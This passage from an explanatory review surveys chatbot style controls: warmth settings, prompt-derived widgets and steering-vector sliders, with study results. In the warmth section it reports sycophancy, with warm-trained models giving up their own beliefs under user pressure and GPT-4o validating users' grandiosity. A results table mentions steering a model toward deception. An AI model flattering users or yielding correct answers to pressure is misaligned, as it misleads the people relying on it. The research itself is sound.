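The second experiment is more informative, because the training examples resembled the tests. One version of each model was trained to answer everything warmly, and the other to match its tone to the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Warm training barely changed the models' accuracy on common misconceptions. But it lowered their scores on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen and 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. The version with matched tones scored higher on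 this test for all three models. Unlike the first experiment, this one had no neutral version, so the training itself may account for part of the drop. Although the study sets out to defend warmth, its results still suggest that using a warm tone for every task does some harm to honesty.

Both teams also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt, which is probably closer to what a menu setting does. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses than from training, though these reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when users stated wrong beliefs. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's mathematics score fell steadily from 0.915 to 0.846 as the prompts became warmer. With the warm prompt from the earlier study, its trivia score fell from 0.732 to 0.620. Llama 3.1 8B's results were erratic. The same prompt raised its mathematics score from 0.390 to 0.646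 but halved its medical reasoning score.

A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts avoided most of the drop in GPT-4o mini's scores. It kept the mathematics score within 0.011 of the baseline and gave the best trivia score of any prompt. A user can't express this conditional preference by setting warmth to "more", but OpenAI could write the condition into the setting itself, and may have done so.

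It is uncertain how far any of this applies to ChatGPT's warmth setting. The research prompt was extreme compared with OpenAI's description of "more" warmth. According to the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the prompt told the model to act as the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to validate feelings. The research also used older models. In *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of behaviours linked to users' delusions, GPT-4o attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 45.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.4.

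Even a test of a current model could mislead if it accessed the model differently from ordinary users. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the same models through different routes and found that, on one measure, moral sycophancy, ChatGPT-5.3 scored about 20% through one route and 45% through another. The most useful experiment would be to ask the questions of Ibrahim and colleagues in the ChatGPT app with warmth set to less, default and more. Until someone runs it, people who turn warmth up should probably expect at worst a small loss of accuracy on plain questions, and be more careful when they are upset or have already told the model what they think.

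### Whether users can tell

A user can check whether the emoji setting works by counting emojis. The warmth setting is harder to check, partly because chatbots vary their answers anyway and partly because users know which setting they chose. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who saw a chatbot as personalised also saw it as warm and competent. Someone who has just personalised ChatGPT may therefore find it warmer whatever the setting does.

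Komando suggests running the same prompt before and after changing the settings. The prompt asks for the three weakest points of a draft and tells the model not to mention what's good about it. This instruction already removes the praise that the settings are supposed to remove, so the two answers could look alike even if the settings work.

A better home test would repeat an ordinary request in new chats, four times with warmth set to "more" and four times with it set to "less". Someone else could then shuffle the eight answers, and the user could try to pick out the four warm ones. A person who was only guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right, because there are 70 ways to choose four answers from eight. Success would show that the setting has a noticeable effect, but not that it leaves the factual content unchanged.

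People are poor at noticing that second kind of change. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants looked up information with a chatbot that was either warm or not. They agreed with the warm one more often when it was wrong. Yet only seven mentioned warmth when asked open-ended questions about the experience, and those seven disagreed about whether it helped.

User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a setting works, because sham controls can raise it too. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found this with social media feeds. It also found that people often blamed themselves when a feed didn't do what they expected, even if the control acted at random. A chatbot user who sets warmth to "less" and still gets compliments might likewise conclude that they worded the question badly.

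Outsiders can test a control without the company's help, as Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, did with YouTube's feedback controls. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos on YouTube. For some volunteers, pressing it sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as "Not interested". For others, it sent nothing, as a placebo. Compared with the placebo, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

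*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) later reported better results for YouTube. Its simulated users watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" repeatedly removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. Real people press such buttons less persistently, and Mozilla counted any recommendation that resembled a rejected video, so both figures may be right. If so, the button works for people who keep pressing it, but most people have no reason to persist when it seems to do nothing.

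Chatbots could show users the effect of a setting much sooner. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) recommends presets as a starting point, with finer controls for those who want them and labels or visualisations that show what each choice changes. For example, a settings page could show a recent answer the user received, rewritten at all three warmth settings, side by side, so the user could see whether the advice changed along with the tone.

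## Widgets made from the user's own prompt

A settings menu covers only the qualities a company picked in advance. Someone who wants a sarcastic blog post, or one that focuses on a phone's camera, still has to type the request. An alternative is to let people type first and then make controls from what they typed. Zhang and colleagues call their version of this Malleable Prompting.

### From phrases to widgets

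Suppose someone asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs that compares the price and hardware of two phones and includes a table. A language model (GPT-5.3 in the prototype) separates the task, which is to write a post comparing the phones, from the preferences about how to do it. It then gives each preference a suitable widget. "Funny" is a matter of degree, so it gets a slider. The number of paragraphs gets a stepper, which raises or lowers it. The table gets a toggle, because it's either included or not. "Hardware" gets a dropdown, which GPT-5.3 fills with alternatives such as the camera or the battery. Users can also select any phrase and attach a widget to it.

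A separate button helps people who don't know what to ask for by adding up to three preferences that the prompt left out. In a study of 12 people, participants used it on 22 of their 24 first prompts and kept the additions unedited in 17 of those 22. They said they valued the suggestions, but they may also have kept reasonable ones because that was less work than replacing them.

When the user changes a dropdown or stepper, the program puts the chosen value into the prompt, so "3 paragraphs" becomes "4 paragraphs". Sliders and toggles instead change the probabilities the model uses to choose each word.

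### How a slider changes the words

The program compares a word's probability without the phrase, $p_0$, and with it, $p_1$. The influence of the phrase on that word is the difference between the logarithms:

$$F = \log p_1 - \log p_0$$

The slider sets a number $\lambda$, which multiplies this influence:

$$\log p = \log p_0 + \lambda F$$

Suppose the word "glitter" has a probability of 0.01 without "funny" in the prompt and 0.04 with it, so "funny" makes "glitter" four times as likely. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the rule gives $0.01 \times 4^{0.5} = 0.02$, and at $\lambda = 2$ it gives $0.01 \times 4^2 = 0.16$. At 3, the top of the slider, it gives 0.64. The program then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the other words keep their proportions to one another, the 0.16 becomes about 0.15 and the 0.64 becomes about 0.41. As $\lambda$ rises, the rule gives lower values to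 words that "funny" makes less likely.

The slider has seven positions from 0 to 3, and each step multiplies a word's probability. In this example, each step doubles the probability of "glitter" before rescaling. A toggle uses the same rule but allows only 0 and 1.

The method works on a phrase the user has just typed, whereas sliders that use steering vectors need some preparation for each quality. But it needs more computation. For every word, the program runs the model once for each slider or toggle, plus two more times, so three sliders require five runs. A graphics processor can do these runs at the same time, which limits the delay.

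When several sliders are in use, the program calculates each one's influence as if its phrase were the only preference, then adds the influences together. Suppose "friendly" and "informal" each make the word "Hey" four times as likely. With both sliders at 1, the program makes it sixteen times as likely before rescaling. Typing both phrases in one prompt might raise the word's probability much less, because the model could treat them as overlapping requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that qualities such as "funny" and "professional" depend on context and can't be fully separated.

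Changing the tone with a slider can also change the content, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. They asked for a playful explanation of what a language model can and can't do, at several slider settings. The least playful excerpt includes a warning that a model may give incorrect or biased information and that readers should check its answers. None of the more playful excerpts includes this warning. The most playful one says not to expect the model to fold your laundry. Zhang and colleagues present the example as one in which the content is preserved, and most of it is, but the missing warning was arguably the most useful part.

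### Tracing words back to widgets

When a user clicks a widget, the prototype highlights the text that the widget influenced. For dropdowns and steppers, GPT-5.3 searches the draft for the exact words that match the chosen value. For sliders and toggles, the program divides each word's probability under the current settings by its probability with only that widget set to 0. Words with a ratio above 1.1 turn green, and words with a ratio below 0.9 turn red. In the example above, "glitter" at $\lambda = 2$ has a ratio of about 15, so it would be green.

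Zhang and colleagues tested the highlights by keeping a finished text fixed, changing one slider and recalculating the probability of every word. A green word should become more likely when its slider goes up and less likely when it goes down. The highlights predicted the direction correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for neutral words. When they moved a different widget's slider, the figure dropped to 60.8%, so the highlights are at least partly specific to their widget.

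Accuracy differed greatly by colour, which the average doesn't show. Green highlights were right 85.1% of the time but red ones only 58.1%, a lower rate than for the neutral words. Users are better off ignoring the red highlights. It may not be possible to fix this completely, because a slider that discourages a word usually keeps it out of the draft, and the program can't highlight a word that isn't there.

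Even a correct highlight shows only whether a word will become more or less likely. Moving the slider produces a new draft, and the word may disappear from it for other reasons. Three of the 12 participants also wanted highlights to cover longer stretches of text than single words. One of them said they judged tone from the text as a whole.

### Writing the number into the prompt

A much easier way to build a slider is to put its position into the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7". *Textoshop*, a text editor with tools modelled on drawing software, does this with a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen3-8B, 100 writing prompts from real chatbot users and 35 qualities, which they varied one, two or three at a time. GPT-5 mini rated how strongly each quality came across on a scale from 1 to 7.

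If the control worked perfectly, each step on the scale would raise the rating by one point. With numbers in the prompt, a step raised the rating by 0.32 on average, so going from 1 to 7 added about two points instead of six. With the probability method, a step added 0.61, or nearly four points over the whole scale. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave similar results (0.31 and 0.58). Unlike the percentages in Tabach's test, "2/7" has no unit, so the model has to supply its own scale.

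Both methods weakened when several qualities changed at once. As measured by GPT-5.4, the probability method's slope fell from 0.74 for one quality to 0.43 for three, and the written-number method's slope fell from 0.45 to 0.26.

Some qualities also responded far better than others. The slope for "tense" rose from 0.10 with numbers in the prompt to 0.99 with the probability method. But for five of the 35 qualities, the probability method did no better than numbers in the prompt. Its slope was 0.10 for "friendly" and 0.25 for "warmth", compared with 0.34 and 0.40 for numbers in the prompt. These exceptions matter because warmth is important enough to users that OpenAI gave it a setting. The method may do poorly here because chat models are already warm by default, so adding "be warm" changes few of the probabilities and leaves the slider little to amplify.

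The slope of 0.61 is also hard to apply to the prototype. The test varied $\lambda$ from −10 to 10 in steps of 3.33, but the slider that participants used covers only 0 to 3, which is less than one step. The slope is therefore weak evidence of whether the slider's seven positions are evenly spaced. Zhang and colleagues chose the slider's range because the effect levelled off at around 3.33 and negative values were hard to interpret. The test of the highlights also moved the sliders much further than any user could.

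Chang and colleagues found that larger models were better at getting amounts right from a prompt alone. Written numbers might therefore do better on a model larger than Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and that would reduce the advantage of the more complicated method. Written numbers also have the advantage of working with closed models.

### Matching a target text

The study compared Malleable Prompting with an ordinary chat interface that used the same Qwen3-8B model. Participants tried to reproduce a finished text, which researchers call a Jeopardy evaluation because contestants on the quiz show start from the answer. In one task, they had 15 minutes to produce three versions of an email about a schedule change: first an informal note to a colleague, then a formal, persuasive email with bullet points to a manager, and finally an apology to a client. They couldn't edit the text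 directly.

Each target had four preferences, such as audience and tone. Raters judged how many of them each text met, without knowing which interface had produced it. Texts met an average of 3.61 preferences with widgets and 3.31 with chat. Over three versions, that is about one more preference out of twelve. Raters marked each preference only as met or not, so an email that was slightly too formal could score as well as one that was exactly right. The study therefore barely tested fine adjustment, which sliders are supposed to be good at.

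Participants' own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed much more. They rated Malleable Prompting 6.58 for comparing drafts, against 3.08 for chat. It also scored higher for understanding how their changes affected the output (6.25 against 3.25) and for a sense of control (6.25 against 4.08). The ratings for conveying what they wanted were 6.00 and 4.75, the only one of these differences that was not statistically significant. That fits the idea that naming a preference in words is easier than setting its degree.

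It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the widgets. The prototype also had suggestions from GPT-5.3, highlights and a diagram of earlier drafts, all of which the chat interface lacked. Adding suggestions and a better version history to an ordinary chatbot might produce much of the same improvement. Participants also knew which interface was new, and the researchers had recruited them through social networks and word of mouth.

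The logs show what people did with the widgets, both in the target-matching tasks and in a later session where they wrote whatever they liked:

| Widget | Number created | Times adjusted | Most common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 277 | 659 | Tone (52%) |
| Toggle | 130 | 63 | Including or leaving out content (64%) |
| Dropdown | 92 | 31 | Audience (47%) |
| Stepper | 31 | 16 | Length (55%) |

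The match between widgets and uses is partly a result of the system's design, because GPT-5.3 could assign widgets automatically and its instructions list words like "formal" and "humorous" as suitable for sliders. People's adjustments are more informative. They moved a slider more than twice on average after creating it, but rarely changed most other widgets. A dropdown for audience mostly recorded a decision that people could have typed just as well. Four participants made a similar point about toggles, which they sometimes found harder to use than deleting the phrase.

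Eleven of the 12 participants preferred widgets when the style of the writing mattered, and seven liked them for reusable templates. Most still preferred typing for simple tasks, so a sensible interface might start as a plain text box and offer a slider only when someone asks for the same quality twice.

### Other things to turn into objects

Malleable Prompting makes widgets from phrases in the user's prompt. Other systems make them from different things, which affects what users can express. In the early framework *Prompt Middleware* (2023), users choose from options that a designer has prepared, and the interface turns their choices into a prompt. This lets the designer build in expert knowledge that users may lack, but the designer must foresee what users will want, as with preset menus.

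Dynamic Prompt Middleware (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2024) generates its options after the user has typed a request. According to *OOPrompt* (Xu, Ma and Chen, 2026), the middleware can present contradictory preferences as a list from which the user may pick only one, and it can tell the model to reconcile or ignore any conflict that remains. Users can also request new options in their own words.

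*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) lets people act directly on the output. A user selects the words "a White Rabbit" in a story, types "add description of its tail", and only those words change. Earlier prompts become buttons, so after typing "synonym" once, a user can apply it to any other word by clicking the new button and then the word. In a study of editing text, code and simple drawings, participants were 50% faster and 25% more successful than with ChatGPT, and used half as many prompts.

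Selecting a passage also limits side effects, because the program prevents changes outside the selection instead of relying on the model to leave that text alone. This is a stronger guarantee than Chang and colleagues' prompts, which instruct the model to preserve existing text. But it protects only the text outside the selection, so it doesn't help someone who wants a whole letter to be warmer without becoming longer.

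*AI-Instruments* (Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues, 2025) presents tools for making images, some of which work much like the widgets above. The program can break a picture's prompt into cards such as "style: illustration", which the user can change or drag onto another picture. A container shows four variations of an image at once, and a lens generates new scenery around whatever the user places in it.

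The most distinctive tool is a brush that picks up a style from one image and applies it to part of another. The user never has to name the style, so this is one of the few controls that let people express a preference they have no words for. A program could in principle do the same with a writer's tone, although readers can't take in a paragraph's tone as quickly as a picture's colours.

All 12 participants saw advantages in these tools over typing, but one said, "It's faster to get exactly what I want with prompting", and another disliked how many actions the tools required. The tools also fall short of Shneiderman's requirement that actions be reversible, because when a user lifts an object off a lens, the program regenerates the image and the result always differs slightly from the original.

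*Composable Prompting Workspaces for Creative Writing* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptCanvas, a large canvas on which writers arrange widgets for parts of a text, such as its tone or a character. Eighteen people wrote an email and a short story with PromptCanvas and with a chat interface. PromptCanvas averaged 82.09 out of 100 on a questionnaire about support for creativity, compared with 61.65 for chat. Participants also found PromptCanvas less mentally demanding and less frustrating. These scores measure how participants felt about the writing process, not the quality of the texts.

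The meanings of widgets on the canvas depend on each other, even though the widgets look independent. If a writer changes a character from a daughter to a son, the names suggested in another widget may no longer fit. Amin and colleagues leave such connections for future work.

Xu, Ma and Chen encountered a stronger form of the same problem. Their system turns the whole prompt into an object with named properties, and a property can contain another prompt, such as a schedule within a travel plan. One participant first asked for a story with a happy tone and a good ending, then changed the ending to a bad one and forgot about the tone. Others ended up with a horror story for children. Separating a prompt into boxes makes each preference easier to edit, but it can also make contradictions between preferences easier to miss. The final version of the system checks for conflicts.

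The 20 people who tried an early version also asked for a way to exclude things. One said that users may not know what they want but do know what they don't want. Several found the suggested rewordings of a property useless because the output hardly changed, and they preferred to give examples.

Eight of the 20 participants returned to test the finished system. Seven preferred it to ordinary prompting for planning a retreat for 50 people. For reports on a delayed project, five found it more efficient, one preferred ordinary prompting and two saw no difference. All eight tried ordinary prompting first, so they had already thought about each task when they used the new system. This may have made it seem better than it was.

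It did worse on a debate about whether to spend money on stocks or a trip around the world. Participants struggled to break an argument into properties and kept writing long sentences in the boxes. An argument depends on how each step leads to the next, and splitting it into separate boxes removes those connections. A persuasiveness slider could make the text more forceful, but the user would still have to type the reasons.

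### When people have both controls and language

All of these systems still involve some typing, so it matters whether people type or use the controls when they can do either. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed 18 people making interactive maps. Two-thirds were professional data journalists, and half had little or no experience with the programming language involved. Each person tried to reproduce three published maps, using a different tool for each: a map editor called cartokit, which has menus and other visible controls; cartokit with an added prompt box; and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that participants could use only by prompting. The prompt box and Copilot both ran GPT-5.

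All 18 people finished the task with both versions of cartokit, but only nine finished with Copilot within the 30-minute limit. The median time was 5 minutes 17 seconds with controls alone and 7 minutes 11 seconds with the prompt box added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a workload scale from 0 to 20, the two versions of cartokit scored 4.3 and 4.9, and Copilot scored 10.0.

When participants had both the controls and a prompt box, they made only 6.14% of their edits through language. Most already knew which control they needed, so they had no reason to describe the change. They used the prompt box mainly for repetitive work, such as giving one layer of a map the same style as another while allowing for differences in the data. Some also used it when they couldn't find the right control, or to attempt an analysis that the controls didn't offer. This split is close to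 the one Hutchins and colleagues predicted in 1985, when they listed repetition among the weaknesses of direct manipulation.

The controls also improved people's prompts. Participants who had used cartokit first often described maps to Copilot in cartokit's terms, naming the type of layer and the data that should set its colour. Of the four less experienced programmers who completed the Copilot task, three had used cartokit first. But one participant avoided asking for certain kinds of analysis because they hadn't seen tools for them in the panel.

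When a user types into Cartokit's prompt box, the model can only make the kinds of edit that the controls make, rather than rewriting the map's code freely. The panel therefore shows the effect of every prompt, and the user can correct or undo it there. Preference controls could work the same way. In a writing tool, typing "a bit warmer" could move the warmth slider by a visible amount, and the user could then nudge it back.

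Maps are an easier case than prose, though, because a layer's opacity has an exact value and changing it doesn't alter the underlying data. All 18 participants had also used mapping or graphics software, while only 11 had programmed with a language model. Writers who use chatbots every day might type much more.

Copilot's poor results are partly out of date. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the same tasks to the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. It completed two of the three maps from the written instructions alone and the third after two corrections from a researcher. Each map took between about 7 and 21 minutes. Many participants had given up on the prompt box after one or two failures, so a more reliable model would probably get more use.

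Better models won't remove the need to check their output. One participant asked for a map coloured by the Democratic lead, but the model coloured it by the total number of votes. The map looked plausible, and the participant didn't notice the error.

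## Sliders that act on the model's activations

Steering vectors take more preparation than Malleable Prompting but less computation, because the program only has to add a ready-made vector to the model's activations.

### How to make a steering vector

To build a slider that runs from budget to luxury for a chatbot that suggests gifts and restaurants, a developer first needs replies that suit each end of the scale. For *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 replies for each end of five such scales. The developer then runs every reply through the chatbot's model and records the activations at a particular layer.

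A common way to find the direction is to subtract one average from the other. If $h(y^+)$ stands for the activations of a luxury reply and $h(y^-)$ for those of a budget reply, the vector is:

$$v = \text{mean of } h(y^+) - \text{mean of } h(y^-)$$

Both sets of replies mention food, shops and places, so most of what they share cancels out. The remainder is mostly what distinguishes luxury from budget.

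This example uses two activations, though a layer of a real model has thousands. If the activations average (3, 1) for luxury replies and (1, 1) for budget replies, the vector $v$ is the difference, (2, 0). The slider sets the steering strength $d$ (α in the earlier formula), and the activations $h$ become $h + dv$ at every token. At a strength of 0.5, activations of (1.5, 4) become (2.5, 4), a move towards luxury. At −0.5, they become (0.5, 4), a move towards budget. At 0, the model behaves as usual.

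Bo and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, then used the classifier's weights as the vector.

Either way, the vector picks up everything that separates the two sets of examples, including differences the developer didn't intend. In one of Bo and colleagues' samples, a model giving advice on camping supplies recommends a safari-style tent when luxury is turned up. It also starts to sound like a hotel concierge ("To ensure your comfort and convenience, I have prepared a comprehensive list of essentials"), a change that someone moving a slider for cost hasn't asked for.

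Some newer methods don't need examples of each new trait because they train a second network to turn a written description of the trait into a vector (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*). This could let users type the name of the slider they want, as they can with Malleable Prompting.

### The working range

A slider needs limits, because a steering vector that is too strong ruins the text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model explaining machine learning while a vector pushes it towards emojis. If the vector is too weak, the model gives an ordinary definition. At a suitable strength, it adds an emoji or two. If the vector is too strong, the answer fills up with emojis and stops making sense. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million answers with three small models and found that the share of successful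 answers rose and then fell as the strength increased.

The activations also carry information about what the user asked and what the model has written so far. Adding a large multiple of one vector can overwhelm this information, and later layers then receive activations unlike any they processed in training.

A steering vector also changes the activations more evenly across tokens than an instruction does. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A constant vector is applied with the same strength at every token, whether that token is "the" or the word that carries the tone.

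To find a usable range, Bo and colleagues tried strengths from −30 to 30 on five open models, using 30 real questions about topics such as restaurants and holidays. They gave each answer a preference score based on how much closer it was to Yelp reviews of expensive places than to reviews of cheap ones, and made similar comparisons for the other scales. They then penalised strengths that raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For example, a strength that moves the preference score by 0.2 but doubles the perplexity counts as only 0.1.

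The usable range was about −10 to 10 for StableLM 2 1.6B and Qwen2.5 7B, and −30 to 30 for Mistral 7B and the two Gemma 2 models. The second range might be wider, because the test stopped at 30. Within these ranges, the penalised score rose almost linearly with the strength.

Users can't be expected to know any of this, so Bo and colleagues' slider shows a scale from −100 to 100, which the program converts to the model's own range. A position of 50 becomes a strength of 15 with Gemma 2 9B, but it should become 5 with Qwen2.5 7B, because 15 is outside that model's range. The difference between models is larger in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), which tested strengths of 1 to 8 on Llama models and 10 to 80 on Qwen models. The strength needed also depends on how the vector was found. On two of Fan and colleagues' three models, a vector from a classifier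 needed about 20 times the strength of a vector from averages.

One conversion per model is still crude. Fan and colleagues found that the range of strengths that worked depended heavily on the trait and, to a lesser degree, on the prompt. For some traits, a small increase in strength took the output from no visible change to nonsense, so most of the slider's range would be useless.

A program can set limits for each trait separately. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) choose the strength that brings out a trait most without raising perplexity by 50% or cutting a standard score for answer quality by 25%. Fan and colleagues offer a way to adjust the strength for each prompt as well. Their classifier uses the activations for the first few tokens to predict whether the finished answer will show too little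 of the trait, the right amount or too much. On traits that weren't in its training data, it scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. A writing tool could use such a prediction to correct the strength before the user sees a bad draft.

### Three ways to set the strength

Even with sensible limits, users may not know where on the scale they belong. Bo and colleagues built three interfaces that differ in who finds the right position:

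- **Select** is an ordinary slider below the chat, which the user can move at any time.
- **Calibrate** shows pairs of answers before the conversation starts and works out a setting from the user's choices.
- **Learn** has no control to operate. The program adjusts the strength according to what the user types.

Calibrate starts with two answers, A and B, generated at different strengths. Suppose A is at −60, fairly far towards budget, and B is at +40, towards luxury. The user answers "slightly B". The program then moves A halfway towards B:

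$$\frac{-60 + 40}{2} = -10$$

The program generates a new answer at −10 and asks again. After two or three rounds, when the two answers seem about equally good, it uses the average of their strengths. If that happened right after the first step, the setting would be +15, the average of −10 and +40.

If every update works this way, the two strengths can only move closer together. Someone who wants +80 can't reach it from a starting pair of −60 and +40, and one careless early answer permanently removes part of the scale.

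Learn adjusts a setting by multiplying an estimate of the user's dissatisfaction by the direction the user seems to want. For example, "I don't like these gifts, they're too expensive" moves the setting towards budget. But the program always picks one of the two directions and counts neutral wording as mild dissatisfaction, so a question about delivery times could move the cost setting in either direction.

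Before the study, Bo and colleagues checked whether typed preferences still affected a steered model. They wanted the slider to set a starting point that users could adjust by typing, so that a person on a budget who types "I want to treat myself!" gets suggestions near the top of an affordable range. Typed preferences about cost made a significant difference only with Gemma 2 9B, so they used that model. With the other four models, users might have struggled to correct a badly set slider by typing.

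Fourteen people then used all three interfaces and a plain chatbot, using each one for a different task: buying gifts, planning a holiday, finding a restaurant and choosing recipes. Beforehand, they rated their own preferences from 1 to 10 on scales such as budget to luxury. The first two columns of the table show correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Interface | Setting and answers | Self-rated preference and answers | Average gap between setting and self-rating | Setting on the right side of zero |
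|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 0.54 | 0.46 | 27.8 | 86% |
| Calibrate | 0.04 | 0.59 | 41.4 | 86% |
| Learn | 0.40 | 0.26 | 50.1 | 57% |
| Prompting alone | n/a | 0.11 | n/a | n/a |

Answers matched people's preferences better with each of the three interfaces than with prompting alone, and best with Calibrate. But the setting Calibrate arrived at had almost no relationship to the answers people got, so it is hard to attribute the better match to the setting.

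One participant's conversation shows how this could happen. The calibration set cost to −75, strongly towards budget, although the participant wanted something more luxurious. They spent the conversation making up for this with typed requests such as "how about reputable or designer options". Prompting can't be the whole explanation, though, because prompting alone produced the worst match. With only 14 people, chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

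The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.46 among 14 people wouldn't be statistically significant, yet Bo and colleagues report it as highly significant. They must have treated each reply as a separate data point, even though replies in the same conversation tend to resemble one another.

The result for Select is easier to interpret because the slider setting, the answers and the self-ratings agree moderately well. Still, two of 14 people put the slider on the opposite side of zero from their own rating. They may have misread the scale or had a particular occasion in mind.

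The four chatbots did not differ significantly in satisfaction, perceived control or how likely people were to use them again. People did expect all three steered chatbots to remember their preferences better than the plain one. All 14 people gave their highest rating for likely use to a steered chatbot: six to Select, five to Learn and three to Calibrate. Random choice would have given the plain chatbot three or four of these top ratings. The plain chatbot was a weak comparison, however, with a small model and no help in writing prompts.

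Some participants valued controlling the slider, while others preferred to talk and let the system work out the setting. One compared Calibrate to an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking whether A or B is clearer. Another found Learn "judgy" when it displayed the setting it had learned. A third pointed out that a number on a slider, like a word, may mean different things to the user and the model. Comparing two answers avoids this problem, at least for the answers shown.

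The scales limited which preferences people could express. The restaurant scale ran from Asian to American food, so a person who wanted Mexican food couldn't indicate that with the slider.

### Which traits respond to steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak made steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them at strengths from 1 to 20. As steering strength increased, the traits became more pronounced and then less so, as in Fan and colleagues' tests. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, so both were already lower at the strength that brought out a trait most.

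They also compared steering with telling the same model to play the part. GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

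Bas and Novak conclude that steering works for tendencies the model already has and fails where the model needs particular knowledge. Llama clearly knows enough about Marie Curie, since it plays her well when told to. Steering probably fails because different questions call for different facts about her life, and one fixed vector can't select among them.

The middle of this ranking is less certain. In a separate analysis of the best strength for each behaviour, Bas and Novak report that character types and formatting did better than personality traits. Public figures came last in both analyses.

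Steering also works poorly for formatting, even though formatting would be the easiest kind of setting to check. Bas and Novak could steer a model towards double spacing, but often not towards capital letters. In Fan and colleagues' tests, steering succeeded in only 7% to 15% of answers for surface features such as emojis, compared with 13% to 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning. These rates are low partly because they include steering strengths that were much too weak or too strong. A designer who wants an emoji setting like ChatGPT's would do better to add an instruction to the prompt.

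Studies disagree about whether a slider works better when the activations for its two sets of examples lie farther apart. Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045), but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent one across several families of models. The disagreement may come from the measurements. Bas and Novak describe theirs both as the distance between activations and as the difference in how strongly the examples show the trait. A developer should probably test each slider directly instead of using this distance to predict whether it will work.

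More examples help in either case. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors made from larger sets of examples could be applied at higher strengths before the text became incoherent.

### Several sliders at once

Most people who want to adjust personality or style will want more than one slider, but steering vectors can interfere with one another in two ways.

The simpler one is overlap, where two vectors point in partly the same direction. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the activations 10 units along the first also moves them 5 units along the second. Hoppe and colleagues found considerable overlap between extraversion and openness, for example, so a user who raises one would also get some of the other.

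The second problem arises because developers usually find each vector using the activations of an unsteered model. Once an extraversion slider changes those activations, the direction that represented neuroticism at a later layer may no longer do so. When several vectors are active, the model's text can become incoherent before its personality changes much.

Hoppe and colleagues' method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, finds the vectors one after another. Suppose extraversion comes first and neuroticism second. The developer finds the extraversion vector in the usual way, then runs the model with that vector switched on at random strengths and records the activations at a later layer. The developer then trains the neuroticism classifier on a mix of these and ordinary activations. Because the extraversion setting varies at random, it doesn't help the classifier tell anxious examples from calm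 ones, so the classifier has to find a direction that works at any extraversion setting. Each later vector has to work with all the earlier ones switched on.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness, all at once. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5:

| Version | Extraversion (aim: higher) | Neuroticism (aim: higher) | Agreeableness (aim: lower) | Perplexity |
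|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors found separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separate vectors barely changed the personality and nearly tripled the perplexity. The new method did far better, and the model's scores on two general tests stayed the same. But perplexity was still 46% above normal and the quality score 23% below, just inside the limits of 50% and 25% that Hoppe and colleagues had set. The answers were also under 15 words each, so the test is weak evidence of whether a long letter would be coherent.

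Separate vectors don't always fail this badly. Bo and colleagues picked the two of their scales that overlapped least, type of cuisine and whether suggestions should suit children or adults, and added the vectors together. Both sliders still worked, with some loss at the extremes.

Even with Sequential Adaptive Steering, total steering is limited, so the safe maximum for each trait falls as more traits become active. An interface with five sliders would have to shorten the range of the others as the user pushes one up, or allow some combinations that produce bad text.

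### Steering compared with prompting

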